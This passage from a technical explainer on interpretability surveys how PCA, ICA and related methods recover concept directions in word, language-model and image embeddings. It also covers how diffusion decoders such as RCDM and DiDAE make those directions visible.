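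The human check adds little evidence that the matched axes are similar. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the axes were similar enough. They agreed with one another 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. Kappa measures agreement among the judges, who could agree perfectly that two axes have nothing in common, but Li and colleagues interpret it as fair agreement between people and the extracted axes.

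### What stays dependent after ICA

ICA assumes that the sources are independent, and for words this is clearly false. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, had already noted that estimated "independent" components often remain dependent, and proposed arranging them on a map according to what dependence was left. Oyama and colleagues measured this dependence in word vectors with the quantity

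E(sᵢ²sⱼ²),

the average over all words of the product of two squared scores. For independent components of variance 1 it equals 1. A larger value means that words with an extreme score on one component tend to have an extreme score on the other as well, even though the scores themselves are uncorrelated.

The value was 1.93 for the components about dishes and beer. It was 2.32 for DNA and acids, where words such as "ribose" contributed most, and 2.00 for Greece and goddesses, because of "demeter" and "hephaestus". For dishes and a component about statesmen and astronomers, it was 0.99.

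Oyama and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare pairs of word lists for 100 components. The model rated a component as closer in meaning to its most dependent partner in 69% of comparisons, and to a component with low dependence in 27%. With the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

Dependence of this size need not ruin the axes. In the two-concept example, the excess kurtosis along an axis at angle θ from the sentiment arm was 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). If the two sources are dependent but still symmetric, an extra term appears:

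6 cos²θ sin²θ (E(s₁²s₂²) − 1).

With the value of 1.93 for dishes and beer, the kurtosis halfway between the arms rises from 3.5 to about 4.9. This is still well below the 7 on each arm, so ICA would choose the same axes. If the value were above about 3.3, the halfway axis would have the higher kurtosis and ICA would return a mixture of the two concepts.

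## When the true factors are known: what PCA and ICA can recover

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind a word vector, so researchers who find components in word vectors can only judge whether they look meaningful. Computer-drawn pictures allow a stricter test, because a program draws each one from a few known settings, such as the colour of the floor and the size of an object. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers those settings from a network's embeddings of the pictures. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when PCA and ICA are guaranteed to recover the settings, proposed two methods for other cases, and tested all four.

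### What counts as recovery

Call the settings of a picture its factors, z = (z₁, …, z_K). A process g turns the factors into a picture x, and the frozen network f turns the picture into an embedding e. Leemann and colleagues assume that the two steps together amount to multiplication by a matrix,

e = f(g(z)) = Dz,

where D has K rows, K columns and full rank, so that different factors never give the same embedding. The columns of D are the writing directions. A discovery method works from the embeddings alone, without z or D, and returns a matrix M whose rows are candidate reading directions. It has recovered the factors if

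Me = PSz

for every picture, where S rescales each factor (and may flip its sign) and P changes their order. Each score then follows exactly one factor. Factors are identifiable when the data and the assumptions together guarantee this result.

The model itself makes the strong assumptions that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors and that each factor moves it only along a straight line.

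### Conditions for PCA and ICA

PCA always recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, their variances all differ, and the columns of D are perpendicular and have length 1. PCA's matrix M is orthogonal, so Q = MD is orthogonal too, and the scores Qz have covariance QΛQᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the factors' variances. PCA's scores are uncorrelated, so QΛQᵀ must also be diagonal, which makes every row of Q an eigenvector of Λ. Because the variances differ, these eigenvectors must lie along the coordinate axes, so each score is a single factor up to sign.

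The two-concept example violated the condition that the columns be perpendicular, and PCA cannot determine the axes when the factors have equal variances. PCA is also not guaranteed to recover the axes when the factors are correlated, even if the axes are perpendicular and the variances differ. Suppose two factors have variances 4 and 1, lie on perpendicular axes and have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance matrix has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), and its leading eigenvector is 17 degrees away from the first factor's axis. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the same correlation puts the leading eigenvector 42 degrees away from that axis.

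ICA needs no condition on D beyond full rank, but the factors must be independent and at most one may be Gaussian. The guarantee holds if the scores are pairwise independent, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes is a much weaker condition than mutual independence.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, ICA cannot distinguish them from 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, which are also independent. PCA sometimes succeeds where ICA fails. If the two Gaussians instead have variances 4 and 1 and D keeps them perpendicular, PCA finds their axes from the difference in variance, which ICA's whitening step removes.

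### What correlation does to ICA

PCA and ICA always return uncorrelated scores. If the true factors are correlated, neither method can return them exactly, however much data it has.

Suppose sentiment and formality take the same values as before but now depend on each other. Of every 100 texts, 85 are neutral in both respects, 5 are non-neutral only in sentiment, 5 only in formality, and 5 in both, always with the same sign. Each factor still has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 7, but their correlation is now 0.5. After whitening, the points lie on three lines through the origin, 60 degrees apart, one for each kind of non-neutral text. The excess kurtosis is 7 along every axis in the plane, so ICA cannot use kurtosis to choose one axis over another.

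The correct reading directions in this plane are 60 degrees apart, but ICA's axes are always perpendicular. Even if ICA found sentiment exactly, its other score would be 1.15(s₂ − 0.5s₁), which would make a positive text of neutral formality look informal.

Weaker correlation does less harm. Suppose each factor is still active in 10 texts out of 100 but only 3 texts have both, which gives a correlation of 0.3. The perpendicular axes with the highest total kurtosis then give 1.04s₁ − 0.16s₂ and 1.04s₂ − 0.16s₁, which are close to the true factors. With 7 such texts and a correlation of 0.7, the highest-kurtosis axes give the sum and the difference of the factors, the same mixtures that PCA found in the original example. The switch happens at a correlation of 0.5. That threshold is specific to the numbers in this example, but ICA can go from nearly right to badly wrong over a modest range of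 correlations.

Factors that are dependent but uncorrelated are less of a problem. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that, except in special cases, the factors remain identifiable as long as knowing one factor's value does not change the average of any other. Two concepts can therefore be strong in the same texts if their signs are unrelated. If the condition fails for even one factor in one pair, the factors generally cannot be recovered from any single higher-order statistic of the kind the paper uses.

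Under their weaker assumption, a method that relies on fourth-order statistics such as kurtosis also requires that no two factors have the same excess kurtosis. In the original two-concept example, both concepts have an excess kurtosis of 7, so the axes halfway between them pass the new test as well as the correct axes do.

Correlated concepts are often the ones a researcher most needs to separate. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most of its training images of them had dark backgrounds. A researcher who found a single direction for "dark and pumpkin-like" would miss the cause of the mistake.

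### Using the network's response to its input

Leemann and colleagues' own methods use how the embedding changes when the picture changes slightly, and do not depend on how the factors are distributed. Suppose z₁ sets the brightness of a bird's wing and z₂ the brightness of its head, and the network uses the writing directions from the two-concept example, so that e₁ = z₁ + 0.6z₂ and e₂ = 0.8z₂. The derivatives of e₁ with respect to the pixels are nonzero on both the wing and the head, but those of e₁ − 0.75e₂ are nonzero only on the wing. So (1, −0.75) is the correct reading direction for z₁, however often bright wings occur with bright heads.

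Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) computes the matrix J of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel, then searches for a matrix M such that no two rows of MJ are nonzero at the same pixel. In practice, it takes the absolute values of the entries of MJ, scales each row to length 1, and uses gradient descent to reduce the overlap between rows over many pictures. The guarantee holds if each factor affects its own set of pixels, which may differ from picture to picture, and if the embedding does not respond to changes in a picture that the factors could not have caused.

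The second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), adapts a principle from *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), a paper on the much harder nonlinear form of ICA. It requires the rows of MJ to be perpendicular rather than disjoint, so two factors may affect the same pixels. This requirement alone is too weak to identify the factors. If one factor controls the left half of the sky and another the right half, their sum and difference can also have perpendicular effects. IMA therefore needs at least two pictures in which the relative strengths of the factors' effects differ.

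Both methods make assumptions about how factors appear in pictures instead of how they occur. For example, a change in overall lighting affects nearly every pixel, so it violates DMA's condition.

### Tests on pictures

Leemann and colleagues first checked the theory on two artificial datasets with exact formulas for the encoder. In the first, three bars change brightness and a fourth moves, which satisfies DMA's condition but not IMA's extra one. DMA scored a perfect 1.00 and IMA scored 0.24. In the second, a single bar changes colour, width and position, so the factors affect overlapping pixels. On this dataset, IMA scored 1.00 and DMA scored 0.26.

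The score, called DCI, is computed by training models to predict each factor from the discovered components. It is 1 if every component is useful for predicting only one factor, and 0 if every component is equally useful for predicting all of them. The team fitted the methods on pictures whose factors were correlated but computed the scores on pictures whose factors were not, so that the correlation would not distort the scores.

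The main experiments used Shapes3D, a set of drawn scenes with six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. To correlate two factors, the team sampled pictures with similar values of both more often. The embeddings came from four kinds of autoencoder designed to give each factor its own coordinate, so the unmodified coordinates were already a strong baseline.

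| Directions | Strong correlation (about 0.8) | Moderate (about 0.45) | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched coordinates | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| PCA | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| ICA | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| IMA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DMA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

(DCI averaged over the four kinds of autoencoder, with floor and wall colour as the correlated pair. The correlations are approximate conversions of the paper's own measure of strength.)

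ICA's score falls by almost a third as the correlation between factors rises, while DMA's hardly changes. Without correlation, DMA has no advantage over ICA. PCA scores much lower than the untouched coordinates at every level of correlation. ICA's average also hides a poor result on one of the four autoencoders, FactorVAE, where it scored only 0.39 even with uncorrelated factors, against 0.65 for the untouched coordinates.

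The differences look small because most of the six factors were uncorrelated and fairly easy to find. When Leemann and colleagues evaluated only floor and wall colour, DMA averaged 0.81, ICA 0.50 and the untouched coordinates 0.62. Results with Gaussian factors were similar. DMA and IMA improved on one autoencoder's coordinates by about 0.145 until the correlation between floor and wall colour passed 0.85. The gain then disappeared, perhaps because the network no longer encoded the two colours separately.

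ICA did best on a network trained only to classify, which is closer to the frozen models researchers usually study. Four yes-or-no factors determined which of eight classes a picture belonged to, and the embeddings formed clusters, so their distribution was far from Gaussian. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65, DMA 0.37 and PCA 0.34. When they were strongly correlated, ICA fell to 0.31, while DMA scored 0.39 and PCA 0.37.

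The new methods lost their advantage on real photographs of a robot arm. Averaged over twelve combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, the untouched coordinates and IMA both scored 0.27, DMA 0.26, PCA 0.19 and ICA 0.18. The autoencoders reproduced the arm only as a blur, so their embeddings may not have contained the factors in usable form.

Finally, Leemann and colleagues looked for 30 directions in the 512-dimensional embeddings of a network that identifies bird species. Since nobody knows the true factors of a bird photograph, they correlated each direction with 312 attributes annotated by people, such as wing colour, and kept the highest correlation. These averaged 0.56 for DMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method with no guarantee of recovering the true factors, averaged 0.55. PCA had the best single direction, at 0.79. Choosing the best of 312 attributes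 raises all these scores, and on average PCA and ICA did barely better than random directions.

### What the factors could be in a language model

No program with known settings produces ordinary text, so for a language model it is unclear what z should be. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat concepts as hidden variables with a few possible values, such as tense or topic, which influence both the text so far and the next word. A language model cannot observe these variables, but it can estimate their probabilities from the text. The paper's central theorem is that the model's final embedding of a text x is approximately

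f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where the list contains one log-probability for every possible value of every concept, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The sources are thus the log-probabilities of concepts given the text, rather than the concepts themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. The log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for two next words is the inner product of f(x) with the difference between the words' stored vectors.
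2. If concepts generate the text, Bayes' rule turns the same quantity into a weighted sum of log p(z | x) over all combinations of concept values, plus a constant and a remainder. The weights depend on the two words but not on the text.
3. An embedding with m dimensions needs m + 1 words whose vectors differ in enough directions. The resulting m equations can then be solved for f(x).
4. If the text almost settles every concept, the probability of a combination is close to the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is close to the sum of theirs.

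When concepts are correlated, the last step is weaker than it looks. Suppose a text has a 99% chance of being neither hostile nor rude and a 1% chance of being both. Each concept has a probability of 1%, so multiplying the two gives 0.01% for "both", whose natural logarithm is −9.2. The true probability is 1%, whose logarithm is −4.6. The gap widens as certainty increases.

The step that discards the remainder also has a problem. Liu and colleagues assume that different next words imply nearly the same distribution of concepts, and prove a lemma that a difference between two averages of log p(z | x) then tends to zero. But the sum they keep from step 2 is also such a difference, so by the same lemma it tends to zero too. The proof therefore doesn't show that the concept terms are larger than the terms it drops, and the formula is better treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

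Even if the formula is right, it does not meet the conditions for ICA, because a yes-or-no concept contributes both log p and log(1 − p), and either one determines the other. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) separates exact links like this from ordinary correlation, in which each factor can still vary by itself, and shows that every exact link reduces the number of factors that can vary freely. As p goes from 0.01 to 0.99, the two log-probabilities move along a sharply bent curve from (−4.6, −0.01) through (−0.7, −0.7) to (−0.01, −4.6). The concept follows a single line in the embedding only if the two columns of A are parallel.

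### Testing Concept Component Analysis

Liu and colleagues recover the log-probabilities with a linear encoder followed by normalisation, and use a linear decoder to reconstruct the embedding. They assume that few concept values are likely in any one text. They can't penalise nonzero entries as an SAE does, because a log-probability of 0 means certainty. Instead, they pass the log-probabilities through a function that behaves roughly like the exponential and penalise the result.

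They trained versions with 32,768 components on embeddings of 200 million tokens (words or word pieces), and tested them on 27 concepts that have word pairs such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they trained a supervised linear classifier and found the component that correlated best with its output, using each component only once. The best version had average correlations of 0.73, 0.80 and 0.81 on three sizes of the language model Pythia, compared with 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76 for the best SAE. It also had a higher average on Gemma 3 1B (0.77 against 0.68) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.79 against 0.73).

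The baseline for these correlations should be above zero, because with 50 word pairs, the best of 32,768 unrelated components would correlate at about 0.4 by chance. One concept had only four pairs, so a near-perfect match by chance would be unsurprising. The comparison with SAEs is fairer because they had the same number of components. However, the published procedure exponentiates all components before correlating them, which suits log-probabilities better than SAE scores. On 113 text classification tasks with few training examples, the differences were not statistically significant.

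Liu and colleagues ran an artificial test that was closer to Leemann and colleagues' approach. They generated data from five yes-or-no factors with an average of ten causal links, the maximum for five factors. They trained a small network to predict missing parts of the data, then compared the components of its embeddings with the outputs of classifiers for the known factors. Their method reached a correlation of 0.81, and the SAE reached 0.64. So a linear method that relies on sparsity instead of independence can still work when the factors are dependent, but Liu and colleagues stress that their theory does not guarantee that individual concepts will be recovered.

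The assumption that the text determines the concepts is also hard to check. For most of the 27 concepts, classifiers on the smallest Pythia model left 0.1 to 0.3 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, and classifiers on larger models left less. But the theorem concerns all concepts together, and if a thousand unrelated concepts each left 0.1 bits, the total would be 100 bits.

### Correlated, numerous and curved concepts

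In language models, the effect of correlation between concepts depends on the method. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and repeated some of them so that, for example, positive sentiment correlated with science. They trained SAEs and supervised classifiers on the embeddings of two frozen language models. The classifiers identified the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well beyond it. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of texts, was unaffected even by complete correlation.

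The same experiments show a limit of scores such as DCI, which assess only how features predict concepts. Most SAE features predicted a single concept, yet adding the best feature for one concept to the embedding often changed other concepts too. A high DCI score is therefore not enough to show that a researcher can change one concept alone.

Language also seems to have far more concepts than an embedding has dimensions. If the two-concept plane gains a third concept with writing direction (−0.6, 0.8), a reading direction for sentiment must be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and only the zero vector is. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats ICA with any number of independent sources in any number of dimensions, provided no two writing directions lie along the same line. But even when the writing directions are known, no matrix can recover three scores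 that vary freely from two numbers.

*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of concepts by subtracting the embeddings of paired texts, such as a post and its reply. Concepts that stay the same within every pair cancel out, so only those that change must fit into the available dimensions. If the changes are sparse and varied enough, an autoencoder trained on the differences provably recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale. This type of SAE withstood complete correlation in Mueller and colleagues' test. The method needs suitable pairs and still assumes that concepts enter the embedding linearly.

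When a factor doesn't follow a straight line in the embedding, PCA can return two components for it, as with the days of the week on a circle. Leemann and colleagues checked their own embeddings for such problems by changing one factor at a time and measuring how the embedding moved. Floor and wall colour followed nearly straight lines that were not perpendicular, and DMA could separate them. In one of the autoencoders they examined closely, neither ICA nor DMA could separate shape from size, most likely because the network encoded both nonlinearly.

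## Image embeddings made visible by a trained decoder

Leemann and colleagues could compare the directions they found with the known factors of drawn scenes, but a researcher working with ordinary photographs has no known factors to use. The researcher can instead train a decoder, a learned inverse that turns embeddings back into pictures, and look at how the pictures change as the embedding moves along a direction. The decoder is now often a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

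### Training a diffusion model to invert an encoder

The encoder is the frozen network under study. Since many different pictures can have nearly the same embedding, a decoder that gave a single answer for each embedding, and learned by reducing squared error, would return the average of all those pictures, which is a blur. A diffusion model draws one of them at random. Its training repeats four steps:

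1. Take a picture x₀ from a large collection and compute its embedding z with the encoder.
2. Mix the picture with random noise ε to get xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε, where αₜ is near 1 for light noise and near 0 for heavy noise.
3. Have the decoder predict ε from xₜ, the noise level t and the embedding z.
4. Adjust the decoder's weights, but not the encoder's, to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

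When the noise is heavy, xₜ contains almost no information about the image, so the best prediction depends mainly on the embedding z, and the decoder learns to use it.

To draw a picture, the decoder starts from pure noise x_T and removes it in steps. Each predicted noise ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean picture,

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε̂)/√αₜ.

DDIM, a deterministic version, takes the next step by mixing x̂₀ with the same ε̂ at a slightly lower noise level, so the starting noise and the embedding together determine the picture. Changing only the starting noise gives a different picture that should have nearly the same embedding.

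DDIM also runs backwards, from a photograph to the starting noise x_T that would produce it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) represents the photograph by its embedding z together with x_T. The embedding contains the information the encoder captures, and x_T contains everything else needed to rebuild the photograph. If a researcher changes z, keeps x_T and decodes, the edited picture should still resemble the original in whatever z does not determine.

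The backward run is approximate. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a loss of fine detail, which is tolerable in small images. It offers an alternative that stores the noise for every step instead of only the first. This reconstructs the image better, but it also puts more of the original image into the part of the code that an edit does not change.

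### What repeated samples reveal

Suppose an embedding records whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, but nothing about the background. If we decode the embedding of one dog picture many times with different starting noise, every sample will show a dog, but the backgrounds will vary. Features that stay the same across samples seem to come from the embedding, and the rest from the noise.

This inference can fail. If 90% of the dogs in the decoder's training pictures stand on grass, about 90% of the samples will show grass even if the embedding doesn't record the background, and seven samples in a row will show it almost half the time. To find out whether the embedding records the background, one has to decode the embedding of a dog photographed on snow and see whether the samples show snow.

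Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) made both kinds of comparison in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, using a decoder they called RCDM. They studied versions of ResNet-50, a common image network whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers, and trained a separate decoder for each on ImageNet photographs. Most of the encoders were self-supervised, meaning that they learned without labels, by giving similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured copies.

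The embeddings contain more information about colour than the training objective would suggest. When Bordes and colleagues turned a photograph grey before encoding it, the samples generated from its embedding were grey too. The samples also reflected changes in object size and background colours, but not vertical shifts. During training, a small extra network called the projector sits on top of the encoder, and researchers usually discard it afterwards. The training objective applies to the projector's output, so the layers below can keep information that the projector removes. Samples generated from the projector's output varied much more and had lost most of the colour information.

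To test the decoder, Bordes and colleagues encoded its samples again and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by their distance from each sample in embedding space. If the decoder worked, the photograph whose embedding it had been given should rank first. That photograph's average rank was 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, both self-supervised encoders, but 5.65 for an encoder trained on labels. For DINO and SimCLR, the samples were closer to the original embedding than any ImageNet training picture was.

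### Principal components in image generators

Researchers looked at pictures along principal axes before these decoders existed. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generator turns random vectors into pictures. The vectors inside a generator need no learned inverse, because the generator's remaining layers convert them into pictures.

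The generator StyleGAN2 first converts its random input into another vector of 512 numbers. Härkönen and colleagues sampled many of these vectors, ran PCA on them and moved along one principal axis at a time. Another generator, BigGAN, has no such vector, so they ran PCA on an early layer and then regressed the random inputs on the component scores. This regression uses the formula given earlier for estimating a writing direction.

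In every generator examined, only about the first 20 components changed the viewpoint or layout, while later ones changed colours, lighting and detail. Single components often mixed concepts. For portraits, the second component turned the head but also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation, so a person had to refine what PCA had found. Other mixtures probably came from the training photographs. For example, making a car sportier also moved it to an open road.

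Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight principal coordinates of a cat picture and randomised the other 504. The cat kept its pose but changed its appearance. When they randomised only the first eight, its pose changed and its appearance stayed the same. As a control, they repeated both tests with eight random directions. Randomising those eight changed almost nothing, and randomising all the others changed almost everything. Differences in variance explain part of this contrast, since eight random directions account for 1.6% of the variance on average and the leading components account for far more, but they do not explain why pose and appearance separate.

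*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) replaced PCA with ICA in this procedure. On StyleGAN2, ICA with 100 components found directions for weight, brightness and background that PCA had missed. The edited portraits also had a lower Fréchet inception distance (20.1, against 25.3 for PCA), which measures how much a set of pictures differs from the originals. However, an edit that changes very little also gives a low distance, and on a smaller GAN the distance did not improve. The evidence that ICA's edits were purer came from looking at examples.

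PCA did worse on a diffusion model. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) recorded Stable Diffusion's activations while it drew 100 pictures of a single concept, and computed 50 principal components of those activations. They then redrew other pictures of the concept with one component removed. For the four concepts they show, most of the top five components had no coherent effect across pictures and were hard to interpret.

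Yet all 50 components together preserved the pictures fairly well. The reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 83.0, compared with 86.2 for the method Chefer and colleagues propose. The components thus span a useful subspace, even though most individual axes mean nothing to a person. Stable Diffusion itself drew the reconstructions, so the result can't be due to a separately trained decoder.

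### Principal components of CLIP

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for pictures and one for text, that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues built a diffusion decoder for CLIP's picture embeddings and used it to examine their principal components. For each of a few pictures, they kept only the first 20 component scores, mapped these back to a full embedding and decoded it. They repeated this with 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 320 components, using the same starting noise each time.

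The early components determined the kinds of objects in the scene, and the later ones their exact shapes. For one picture, the early components seemed to encode food and perhaps a container, while later ones specified tomatoes and a bottle. In a related measurement, 319 of the 1,024 components were enough to reconstruct the embeddings with less than 1% error.

The pictures support an order from coarse to fine, but they give no information about individual components. A reconstruction from 20 components depends only on the subspace they span, so rotating the axes within it would give the same picture. Fixing the starting noise makes successive steps easier to compare, but it also means a reader can't tell which objects in the 20-component picture come from the embedding and which the decoder added by chance.

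In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) found a similar order among individual components of CLIP's text embeddings. With names of animals, vehicles and foods, the first component put a British Shorthair cat far from an SUV but two cat breeds close together. On the fourth, differences between breeds stood out more and broad categories were closer together. The choice of names favours this result, because differences between broad categories are likely to account for much of the variance in a list that covers several of them.

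A decoder can also reveal information in an embedding that the encoder's label probabilities don't reflect. When Ramesh and colleagues put the word "iPod" over a picture of an apple, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder still generated apples from the embedding, and never an iPod.

A principal component can also separate pictures by something people can't see. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) ran PCA on the CLIP embeddings of human-made and AI-generated paintings. The two groups largely separated along the first two components, although PCA used no labels.

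Asperti changed the pixels directly, without training a decoder, to find out what the first component measures. Starting from an AI-generated painting x₀, an optimiser searched for a small change δ that would raise or lower the score of x₀ + δ on the component, with a penalty on rough changes. In four examples, no pixel changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paintings looked almost identical afterwards. One of them still moved from 0.03 to 0.43 on the first component, a large step given that the four had started between −0.45 and 0.03. The average shift in a later experiment on the whole collection was only 0.079, so these were strong cases.

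Asperti found that the separation survived conversion to grey and a reduction to 112 by 112 pixels, so neither colour nor very fine texture accounts for most of it. A linear model predicted 41% of the variance in the first component's scores from statistics describing edges at several scales and how those scales interact, and a small neural network predicted 60%. The component therefore tracks the origin of a painting, but nobody has fully identified the visual property behind it.

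A diffusion decoder might have made the same component look different. It generates natural-looking pictures, so moving along the component would probably have produced visible changes that tend to accompany the score in the decoder's training data, such as a different style or subject. Optimising the pixels instead finds a very small change that is enough to move the score, whether or not real paintings differ in that way.

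### DiDAE: changing one component of a photograph

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use a diffusion decoder to find and correct shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, a classifier for blond hair may rely on gender if most of the blond people in its training photographs are women. Their method, DiDAE, edits a photograph along one component of a frozen encoder's embedding:

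1. Compute the photograph's embedding z.
2. Run the decoder backwards to find the starting noise x_T.
3. Compute the score cₖ = vₖᵀz, where vₖ is the component's direction and has length 1.
4. Reflect the embedding along that direction, z′ = z − 2cₖvₖ.
5. Decode z′ with the same x_T.

The reflection turns the score cₖ into −cₖ. Since the directions are perpendicular to one another, the other scores stay the same.

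Without labels, Bender and Morik obtain the directions by singular value decomposition (SVD) of the embedding matrix, which gives the principal components if the embeddings have mean zero. If the mean is not zero, reflection can move a score outside the range of real photographs. For example, scores between 4 and 6 would move to between −6 and −4. With labels for the true factors, Bender and Morik use the Procrustes method to rotate the embeddings to align with the labels.

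Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on the Square dataset, artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The images vary in four factors: the square's intensity, the background's intensity, and the square's horizontal and vertical positions. Reflecting the first SVD component clearly changed the square's intensity, and reflecting the fourth changed the background's. The other two components both affected position, without separating horizontal from vertical. Bender and Morik point out that two diagonal axes describe position as well as the usual axes do, and PCA cannot determine which axes to use when the variances are equal.

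Bender and Morik had trained the Square encoder to predict exactly these four factors, so its embeddings were almost certain to contain them in a simple form. This makes the match with the two intensities weaker evidence for SVD. The experiment shows that the decoder can make such components visible, but not that SVD would find them in a network trained for something else. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they used a CLIP-type encoder. The components they show changed various attributes that correlate with being male, but CelebA has no exact factors to compare them with.

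### Flip rates, gain and speed

To compare DiDAE with other editing methods, Bender and Morik trained classifiers on data with a deliberate shortcut. In 98% of the training pictures, the background intensity corresponded to the square's class or, in pictures of people, gender corresponded to hair colour. Some classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and others were linear classifiers trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings.

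For this test they replaced the reflection with a step designed to reverse a particular classifier. If w is the weight vector of a linear classifier, the edited embedding is

z′ = z − 2(wᵀz/wᵀvₖ)vₖ,

so that wᵀz′ = −wᵀz. For ResNet-18, they first fitted a linear classifier that imitated its answers.

The flip rate is the percentage of edited pictures that change the answers of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. Requiring both should exclude changes that exploit a quirk of one network. The gain is the percentage by which retraining with the edited pictures reduces the classifier's error rate.

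| Method | Square, ResNet-18 | Square, frozen encoder | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 / 0.0 | 6.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 18.3 | 10.5 / 24.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.5 / 19.9 | 11.5 / 31.5 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 / 8.8 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 12.0 / −5.6 | 11.5 / 23.8 |
| SCE | 36.0 / 88.8 | – | 92.0 / 23.4 | – |
| DiDAE, SVD directions | 17.5 / 75.7 | 10.0 / 74.4 | – | – |
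| DiDAE, Procrustes directions | 17.5 / 82.6 | 22.5 / 70.4 | – | – |
| DiDAE, faces | – | – | 42.0 / 20.4 | 49.0 / 38.5 |

(Each cell gives the flip rate and then the gain, both in percent.)

DiDAE's clearest advantage is speed, because it needs no optimisation for each picture. On one graphics processor, it produced about 64 edited pictures a second for Square and 12 for faces. FastDiME produced about 3 a second for Square and 1 for faces, and the other methods produced at most one every 50 seconds.

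SCE beat DiDAE on both ResNet-18 classifiers, by a wide margin in flip rate and a smaller one in gain. Bender and Morik suspect that DiDAE loses detail when it runs the decoder backwards, and that some edited embeddings fall outside the range the decoder can handle. SCE can't be used on the frozen encoder, where DiDAE had the highest flip rates and gains.

Even there, the flip rates are low for a method that chooses its step to reverse the classifier. The edited embedding z′ lies on the other side of the classifier's boundary by construction, so the classifier's answer would change every time if the decoded picture had this embedding. But both networks' answers changed for only 10 to 49% of pictures. The decoder must often have lost the edit, or the second network did not respond to it. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the step becomes very large when a classifier hardly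 uses component k, because wᵀvₖ is then close to zero.

The gain can still be high because the classifier is retrained on edits that leave the relevant feature unchanged. A person or a program compares each edited picture with its original. If the square's intensity or the hair colour has not really changed, the edited picture is added to the training set with its original label, which teaches the classifier to ignore whatever did change. On Square, this raised ResNet-18's average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut from 51.1% to 91.9%, compared with 78.6% for the best earlier correction methods. On faces, accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%, a gain of about 16% rather than the 20.4% in the comparison above.

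Bender and Morik also compared this augmentation with projection, which removes the unwanted direction from every embedding. On the frozen Square encoder, average accuracy was 73.4% with neither method, 87.6% after projection and 92.4% after augmentation. On faces, the figures were 55.0%, 66.8% and 72.3%.

They attribute the difference to redundancy. An encoder may store the same information along several perpendicular directions, and projection removes only one of them, while editing the picture changes them all. Projection also discards useful information if the direction mixes the shortcut with the feature of interest. If this explanation is right, moving along a direction can visibly change a concept even when that direction doesn't contain everything the embedding records about it. The comparison does not test the explanation directly, because augmentation also benefits from the judgements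 about which edits left the relevant feature unchanged.

### Detail that comes from the decoder

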